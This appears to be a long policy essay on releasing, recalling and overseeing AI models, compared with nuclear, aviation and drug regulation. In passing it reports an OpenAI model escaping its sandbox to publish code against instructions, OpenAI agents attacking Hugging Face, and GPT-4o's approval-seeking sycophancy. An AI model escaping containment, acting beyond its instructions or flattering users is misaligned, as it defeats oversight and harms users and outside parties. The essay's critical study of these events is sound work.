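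| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, which supports the claim that society adapts, but the number still unpatched tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more.

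Some of the waiting reports do not need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by early November. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The wrong reports still take time, because somebody has to read each one to find out that it is wrong.

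Independent checking is also slow. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17%. The firms confirmed 94% of those as real, but real flaws are not always serious. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

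VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of individual findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. The figure of 629 counts every reported flaw that maintainers have released a patch for, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of adaptation, although a patch protects only the users who install it.

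Neither number includes most repairs that companies make to their own software, such as those reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Business customers also used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Adaptation has been fastest in organizations that employ people with the time and authority to make repairs.

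By May, some volunteers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In August the company set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Divided equally, the fund would provide about $51,000 for each of the 680 projects that have received reports.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the usual deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 for reports made on or after 1 January 2027. The company may grant a 14-day extension, and it promises to send reports at a pace that maintainers can sustain. Repairs take two weeks on average, but that figure counts only completed repairs, so it leaves out the slowest cases, which are the most likely to miss a deadline. When Anthropic published the average, maintainers had patched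 only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported.

### More flaws, and less time to fix them

Glasswing accounts for little of the increase in known vulnerabilities. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker had counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Only 442 of the 2026 records credit Anthropic. VulnCheck attributes most of the year's increase to AI, but the public records do not show which vulnerabilities AI found.

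VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. At that rate, an increase in total flaws from 48,150 to 100,222 means an increase in exploited flaws from about 670 to about 1,400. Google's narrower count also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. That is about two-thirds more per month.

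Other figures are more encouraging. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a recount that found little growth in the number of flaws that most urgently need patching. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, compared with about six at the usual rate. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers. Defenders may instead have had enough of a head start to fix the dangerous flaws first, and two cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

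Defenders have less time than before. Lichtenberg reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first six months of 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, which reveals what the patch repaired. Each patch then helps attackers break into computers that don't have it yet.

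Former security officials said that pressure to patch flaws quickly can make failures more likely (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed recent glitches at banks on real-time security patching prompted by AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

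The evidence does not cover every outage that month. Microsoft traced its nearly 24-hour outage to a bug in a July update. The US transportation secretary blamed the grounding of all flights on a contractor replacing copper cables. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026) found that the broader story of AI-driven patches rested on three anonymous sources.

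### Schools

Schools have had longer to adapt to AI than software maintainers have had to adapt to Mythos, but they have made less progress. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, and lifted the ban that May. In September 2026, Education Week reported that the city was banning generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all its students.

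The districts had little evidence to guide them. A Stanford review, which Education Week covered in November 2026, found 1,686 papers on AI and learning, but only 52 of them could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

One of the better experiments shows how late the evidence comes. In the autumn of 2023, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom used GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Students given an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam where they could not use it. A version that gave hints largely avoided this harm. The study appeared in a journal in June 2025, about two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT.

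The study's main lesson may still apply, since newer models can also do students' homework. But teachers cannot tell from the study how much a newer model helps or harms students. A ban gives schools time to find out only if someone runs trials while it lasts. A ban also doesn't stop pupils from using chatbots at home.

### Why a head start still helps, and whom it leaves out

Staged release can be better than sudden release even if society adapts slowly and never catches up completely. The flaws Mythos Preview found were already in the software, and releasing the model to everyone in April would have given attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day. Even a few weeks of restricted access let Mozilla close 271 of the flaws first. Glasswing also prompted other organizations to scan their own code with public models, so the announcement helped people who never had access to Mythos.

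How much a head start helps defenders depends on how many flaws they close, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a network has ten flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and each has the same independent chance of repair. If that chance is 50%, defenders close all ten in about 0.1% of such networks, and if it is 90%, they do so in about 35%. A short head start may therefore protect few networks completely, although it still makes an attacker's search harder.

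People also cannot prepare for something they do not know about. Before Anthropic reports a flaw, its ledger shows only a date and a coded fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that the details have not been altered. This keeps the flaw from attackers, but a hospital that runs the affected program also learns nothing until a patch appears. The need to keep information from attackers is a weaker reason for secrecy about a model's behaviour. Hugging Face could not prepare for the agents that attacked it in July, because OpenAI had not told outsiders what the agents had already done inside its own network.

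Smaller steps do not solve the problem of consent either. Someone who decides not to use Claude still cannot choose their bank's software or the tools of the people who attack it. Bank customers resemble the neighbours in the 1955 Geneva paper on reactors, who, unlike the staff, had not knowingly accepted the danger. Citizens can consent to shared risks through their elected representatives, but this requires legislation, one of the slowest forms of adaptation. In December 2026, Leiserson was still asking Congress, in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, to strengthen the institutions that have to deal with AI-enabled attacks.

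People can become dependent on a technology before they know how to use it safely. Businesses now connect AI assistants to their own systems through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the protocol, and that many still had no fix in late November. Rapid adoption can be mistaken for successful adaptation, and it makes a later withdrawal more disruptive. Anthropic apologized to its customers for the disruption when it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

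### Preparing a reactor's neighbours

Nuclear regulators require that the public be prepared before a reactor runs at full power. Since 1962, American rules have required an area around the reactor that the operator controls, a thinly populated zone beyond it, and a minimum distance to the nearest town of about 25,000 or more people. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC also began requiring reasonable assurance that the authorities could protect people in an emergency.

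For a large reactor, the operator and local authorities plan to evacuate or shelter people within about ten miles and to control food and water within about 50. They must be able to alert people in the ten-mile zone within about 15 minutes, and they hold a joint exercise every two years. The deaths that officials linked to the Fukushima evacuation show why practice matters.

A community's refusal can keep a finished plant from operating. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, declared that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant, and it refused to take part in emergency planning. The owner tested the reactor at low power but never ran it commercially. The NRC later began accepting a company's own emergency plan when a county refused to provide one, and it granted Shoreham a full-power licence in 1989. By then the owner had agreed to give up the plant, which had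 cost more than $5 billion.

In May 2026 Anthropic made the general release of a Mythos-class model depend on its own safeguards and set no minimum share of flaws that others had to patch first. A rule like the nuclear one might have required the company to show that banks, hospitals and power companies had fixed the most dangerous flaws, with an outside body checking the evidence. That would have given slow organizations a veto over the release, as Suffolk County had over Shoreham, and a competitor might have released a similar model in the meantime. Drawing the boundary would also be harder, because an attacker can reach a computer anywhere in the world. Regulators would have to choose which systems must be ready by how much harm their failure could do, rather than by their distance from the developer.

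## Recalling, grounding and withdrawing a system

Regulators who demand proof of safety before operation also need a way to stop a system when the proof turns out to be wrong. The FAA had that power over the Boeing 737 MAX, but did not ground the model until a second plane had crashed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A badly calibrated sensor had indicated that the nose was too high. A program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

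Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive instructing crews to use a revised procedure if the fault occurred, until Boeing changed the software. On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that never changing it would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and relied on pilots to handle the fault until then.

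By the FAA's figures, the short-term risk was low. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Between the two crashes, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and accumulated roughly 113 aircraft-years. If the risk was the same for every aircraft and every year, the chance of another crash in that time was about 1.2%.

But the staff had assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. By December 2018, investigators also knew of two crews who had met the fault in flight. The first recovered with help from an off-duty pilot, and the second crashed in the same aircraft the next day. If one crew in four would have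 failed, the chance of a second crash by March was about 25%.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China, Britain, Germany and several other countries grounded the aircraft within two days. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA said it still had no basis for doing so. It grounded the aircraft the next day, after wreckage and better satellite data showed similarities to an earlier 737 MAX crash. Canada did the same that day. Its transport minister said the satellite data was not conclusive but had crossed the threshold for action, GeekWire reported.

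The FAA's grounding order did not depend on proof of the cause. In *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the acting administrator cited the "possibility of a shared cause" and declared an emergency. The order took effect immediately, without Boeing's consent. Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again, and anyone with a substantial interest could challenge the order in court. The FAA could probably have used the same power in November 2018, when it knew that MCAS had contributed to the Lion Air crash.

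The Boeing 737 Max was grounded for 20 months, the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history (Levin, 2020, *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*). The FAA (2020) listed seven safety issues that Boeing had to resolve. MCAS now had to compare readings from two sensors, act only once each time they showed the nose too high, and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review.

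Other people checked the work too. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes tests with crews from four airlines, audits of the software, and a board of experts who had played no part in the original approval. When the FAA lifted the order in November 2020, its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) still required airlines to install the new software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a readiness flight with each aircraft. Pilots also needed new training. Europe's regulator, EASA, did its own review of the design and published its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) two months after the FAA lifted the order.

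One of the seven issues was unrelated to the sensor. While re-examining the whole system, Boeing and the FAA found a rare computer fault that could also have moved the tail surfaces dangerously, and Boeing added a monitor to stop it. A review limited to the known failure would probably have missed this fault. OpenAI's replays had the same limit because they covered only failures its long-running model had already shown.

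### Cars, drugs and reactors

Car recalls are usually slower and less complete. An American carmaker must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect, and must repair it for free. The agency can order a recall, but carmakers start nearly all of them. Owners then have to bring in their cars, and often a quarter or more never do. Software updates can shorten this step. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add safeguards to its Autopilot system, mostly by sending an update over the internet. Four months later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, because updated cars were still crashing.

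Drug companies can stop sales quickly, but they cannot undo doses already taken. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial found that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it over five years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally offer a company a hearing before revoking a drug's approval, but the health secretary can suspend approval at once if the drug is an imminent hazard, as the government did with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

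A withdrawn drug can also return to the market under tighter control. The makers of Tysabri, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales in February 2005 after some patients developed a rare brain infection. The FDA allowed sales to resume in 2006, but only to patients who enrolled in a programme that monitored them for the infection.

Nuclear regulators can shut down a plant solely because the proof that it is safe no longer holds. In March 1979, two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in the computer program used to calculate whether their pipes would survive an earthquake, although no pipe had broken. The owners had to redo the calculations and strengthen some supports before restarting. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for about two years after learning that operators had been sleeping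 on duty. An AI developer that followed the same rule would withdraw a model if it found that the model's safety tests were invalid, even if the model had done no harm.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

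Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company went ahead because its automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave those results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. None of the automated tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy.

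The users' approval was weak evidence, and less independent than the testers' assessments, because OpenAI had also used it in training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained partly to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, whereas the FAA took 135 days to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash.

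OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before later launches, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even without firm numbers, and to let volunteers try some updates early. These are sensible changes, but no outsider had to confirm that OpenAI had made them.

### Attachment and dependence

A rollback is easiest a few days after a release, while people still remember the old version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the model as a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI had already rolled back one update to GPT-4o because the model was too eager to please. If a fault makes people fond of a model, they will resist the model's removal more strongly the longer the fault lasts.

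Withdrawing a model can also disrupt other companies' products. Businesses tailor their instructions and tests to the model they use, so a replacement may break the product. Developers therefore usually announce months ahead that they will retire an old model. They cannot give such notice when a model is dangerous, and Anthropic's customers had little chance to prepare when the company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When the 737 MAX stopped flying, airlines could put passengers on other aircraft. A hospital or bank that depends on one AI model needs a tested substitute, such as an older model or a way to do the work without AI.

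### Who can order an AI recall

The EU has the clearest legal power. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

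*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can demand documents, then evaluate the model, and then request changes or, in the most extreme case, a recall. The Office may first discuss the problem with the company, and the Commission can make the company's promises legally binding. The process gives the company a chance to correct mistakes, but it could be slow in an emergency. Article 93 sets no conditions for a model's return, so the Commission would have to write its own equivalent of the FAA's seven issues.

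The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By October the office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

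Two weaknesses could limit these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising such models by 2030. The office also needs to hear about problems, but Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

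*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about which models the Act covers. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that it may apply to models a company never releases publicly. If it does not, the Commission could recall a chatbot but not an internal prototype like the one that did most of the damage in July.

No American agency has a general power to recall an AI model. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models in settlements over misused data, but its authority concerns unfair or deceptive business practices. The federal government can also restrict who receives a technology abroad through export controls, which it applied to Anthropic in June 2026. The European Commission warned that these controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be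 discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). Export controls can cut off foreign customers while leaving a faulty model running in the United States.

State laws focus on disclosure. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither law gives an official the power to ground a model as the FAA grounds an aircraft. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

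### Copies that nobody can recall

Even an agency with full recall powers could do little to recall an open-weight model. It could order the developer to stop publishing the model and ask websites to remove it, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep running and sharing them.

People who download an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training changes a model's responses more than the knowledge stored in it. In 2023 Gade and colleagues showed that they could remove the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. A developer therefore has to judge an open-weight model by what it could do after someone has tried to make it dangerous.

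Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The copy was still less capable than o3, a model OpenAI had already judged below its threshold for high risk. This is a good test to require before an irreversible release, but its result can go out of date if someone later finds a better training method or gives the model more powerful tools.

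Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model kept its other abilities and resisted attempts to teach it the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Filtering can therefore make misuse harder, but it doesn't make it impossible, because the model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool.

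The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, cancelling about a sixth of the gain over its predecessor, which had scored 33%. If each attempt had an 81% chance of success, and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried twice would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November.

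The ability to hack is probably harder to remove from a model than knowledge of biological weapons. A model that can write and repair complex software already has many of the skills needed to break into it, and a developer cannot filter out those skills without ruining a useful product. Moonshot's effort was worthwhile, but its measured effect was too small to be the main argument for an irreversible release.

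Publishing weights also has advantages. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments without asking a company for permission. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere. Nobody, including the developer, can suddenly withdraw or alter the version that users depend on. Open weights also give users more models to choose from, which is the kind of variety that Wildavsky wanted in energy supply.

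Supporters of open release also argue that a release should be judged by the risk it adds. If equally capable weights are already public, withholding another set may deprive people of the benefits without stopping any attackers. This argument is persuasive for ordinary models but much weaker for the first open model to gain a dangerous ability, because every later developer could use that release to justify its own. The benefits of openness also don't require every model to be open, since a developer could publish a weaker model for general use and give researchers supervised access to the strongest one.

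### What remains after a withdrawal

A developer can withdraw a hosted model completely without undoing its effects. People who lost something by taking GPT-4o's bad advice in April 2025 did not get it back when OpenAI restored the old version.

In one harmless example, OpenAI's long-running model published work against its instructions. OpenAI had asked it to improve on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much the small model's parameters change at each step. It then got around its sandbox and posted the method on GitHub, a public website for sharing code.

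OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, and together they cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had read the post during an outside company's evaluation. An unauthorized action by one developer's model had therefore influenced the work of another developer's model, and neither closing the post nor pausing the first model could reverse that.

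Nobody had reason to undo this discovery, since it made training more efficient. But a working attack on hospital software could have spread in the same way. People would then have had to repair the software, warn its users and look for break-ins, which OpenAI could not have done alone. A plan for withdrawing an agent should therefore include a record of everything it changed or sent outside, and the names of people who can help contain the damage.

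### Ranking releases by reversibility

These cases suggest an order, from the release that a developer can most easily reverse to the one it cannot reverse at all.

| Type of release | What the developer can undo | What may remain | Proof needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in a sealed sandbox | Stop the test and delete its results | Damage from an escape | Containment that withstands attack by a model of this skill |
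| Internal deployment | End staff access within minutes | Code and decisions already in use | Working monitors, limits on tools, and written conditions for stopping |
| Hosted model for trusted users | Close accounts | Answers and files that users have saved | Tests of likely misuse and checks on who gets access |
| Public chatbot | Restore an older version in about a day | Advice people acted on, and their attachment | Tests on realistic conversations and a rehearsed rollback |
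| Hosted agent inside other companies' systems | Cut off access, at the cost of breaking products | Changes to outside systems | A safety case for each kind of use, complete logs and a tested substitute |
| Open weights | Stop official downloads | Every copy | Evidence that the model is acceptably safe with its safeguards removed and better tools added |

The order assumes that the weights of the first five types stay secret. If someone steals them, even an internal model becomes as hard to recall as an open one, so the developer also needs evidence that its security can prevent theft. The evidence needed depends as much on the possible harm as on the type of release. An open-weight model that only translates recipes needs less evidence than a hosted agent that controls a power station, although only the agent can be switched off.

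A developer can reasonably release a hosted model with some uncertainty about its safety if it can reliably withdraw the model. It has to show that the rollback works, that the earlier version does not share the fault, and that someone with the authority to order the rollback will do so on incomplete evidence. The FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the United States in a day, but it spent more than four months waiting for a software fix. A developer cannot withdraw open weights after publishing them, so it has to provide all the proof of safety beforehand.

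## How safety margins erode

When an operator proves that a system is safe, the proof depends on people running the system in a certain way. If everyday practice drifts, the proof no longer applies. The power to stop the system also becomes less useful, because the people who hold it have grown used to the changed practice.

### Pressure towards an unseen boundary

In a 1997 paper, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how safety margins erode. He pictured everyday work as movement inside a space with three edges: bankruptcy, overwork and loss of control over the hazard. Managers who cut costs move the work away from bankruptcy, and staff who find easier methods move it away from overwork. Both pressures push it towards loss of control.

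People can usually tell when bankruptcy or overwork is close, because the accounts show losses and tired staff complain. Nothing comparable shows how close an accident is. Defence in depth can hide the danger further. If a team skips a check while two other layers of protection still work, nothing happens, and the team concludes that the check was unnecessary. Another team may be drawing the same conclusion about its own layer. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counter this drift, but only as long as managers kept them up.

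Success makes the erosion worse, because a clean record can make shortcuts seem harmless. Suppose a plant has a 0.1% chance of disaster in its first year, and its staff then take one new shortcut a year, doubling the annual risk each time. They have about a 94% chance of getting through six years without a disaster, although the risk in the sixth year is 3.2%. The risk in the seventh year is 6.4%, slightly more than in the previous six years combined.

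### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches thick, sealed each joint, and the designers had not expected the gas to damage them.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to accept damage to the boosters' O-ring seals. She called the process the normalization of deviance. Engineers found a sign of danger, investigated it, explained it and classed it as an acceptable risk. They then judged the next sign by that new standard.

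| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches | Blamed the protective putty and changed how workers applied it |
| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.09 inches, and found that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing |
| 12th, August 1984 | Soot had passed a primary ring for the first time | Accepted the risk, partly because a second ring lay behind it |
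| 15th, January 1985 | Soot had passed two primary rings after a launch at 53°F (12°C) | Concluded that cold made leaks likelier, but called the condition acceptable |
| 17th, April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had reached the ring behind it | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

Before the space shuttle's 25th launch, forecasters expected temperatures below freezing. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. Some of those involved later testified that they had felt obliged to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. Miles Brundage feared a similar reversal of the burden of proof at OpenAI when he criticized its account of GPT-2.

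The engineers could have made a stronger case from the data they had. They looked for a link with temperature only among flights with damaged O-rings, and saw no clear pattern. Before Challenger, NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights. The type of joint that failed on Challenger had been damaged on all four of those launched below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 launched in warmer weather. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250. NASA had been treating the undamaged flights as proof of a safety margin rather than as a comparison for the damaged ones.

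The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, attacked that reasoning. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because an O-ring failed only when cut three times as deep as the erosion seen in flight. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion "was a clue that something was wrong". He also reported that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000. Even at a risk of 1 in 25, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row would have been 38%.

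Vaughan found that NASA's staff had mostly followed its procedures, contrary to the common view that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to schedule. Even so, in July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failure of the joint could kill people.

### When each unit drifts separately

In other cases, practice moves away from the written rules. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, described an example from 14 April 1994, when two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people.

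The rules required fighters to check the area before other aircraft entered, and everyone inside it to use the same radio channel and identification code. Snook used the term "practical drift" for the way helicopter crews, over nearly three years, got used to entering early, staying on a different channel and using the code meant for flights outside the area. These habits caused no trouble while the helicopters and fighters worked apart. When the two met, the fighter pilots assumed that everyone else was following the written rules, so they mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones.

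OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests shortly before the Hugging Face breach partly because the people in charge did not know what colleagues on other teams had already seen.

### Rust at a licensed reactor

Drift can happen under a strict licence too. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick and not designed to hold the pressure, was keeping the water in.

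Staff had seen signs of the leak for years. They found acid deposits on the lid during several refuelling shutdowns but did not remove them all, partly because the structure above the lid was hard to reach through. They had put off a modification that would have improved access. From 1999, rust particles clogged the filters on radiation monitors so quickly that staff had to change them as often as every other day, instead of about once a month. Staff got better at changing the filters but did not find the source of the rust.

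Cost also influenced the NRC. In 2001, after other plants found cracks in similar parts, it wanted Davis-Besse to inspect the lid by the end of the year, and its staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its next refuelling in March 2002. They compromised on 16 February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made that decision largely to limit FirstEnergy's costs. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections, so drift explains only part of the failure.

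The NRC later estimated that the plant's chance of core damage in the year before the discovery was about 6 in 1,000, six times the threshold for a "significant" precursor. Proving the plant safe before it operated had not stopped the margin from shrinking. But the licence forbade any leak through the vessel, so once workers found the hole, nobody could call it normal. The plant stayed shut for two years.

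### Less time for testing

AI developers face both of the pressures Rasmussen described. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

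In its revised Preparedness Framework, published days later, OpenAI wrote that it could now release better models more often and so needed evaluations that could keep up. Every model the policy covers goes through automated tests. If the scores stay below levels set in advance, the company's safety advisory group may decide that no deeper study is needed. The group can also ask for slower work by experts, partly to check that the automated tests are reliable.

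A short automated test can be better than a long manual one, so a shorter test period does not by itself show drift. OpenAI could find out whether its safety margin has shrunk by having experts who haven't seen the earlier results keep testing some models for several months after release, then publishing what the quick tests missed. If the quick tests missed nothing serious in several models, OpenAI would have good evidence that it had saved time without reducing the margin.

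### A clause about rivals

The same revision lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI would deploy a model only if it rated the remaining risk as medium or lower after adding safeguards. To adjust its requirements under the new version, OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

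Critics read the clause as permission to follow the least careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50%. The requirement to be more protective than the rival would allow OpenAI to drop to 60%, and lower still if the rival weakened its safeguards further. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would prevent this. The drop would be easier to defend if attackers could get equally good help from the rival, and much harder if OpenAI's model were more capable.

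The duty to announce a change helps protect against drift, which usually goes unnoticed. If OpenAI ever uses the clause, the relevant evidence will be whether an outsider confirmed the rival's release and whether OpenAI restored its safeguards once the rival improved. It would be drift if OpenAI lowered its requirements after each bad release and never raised them again.

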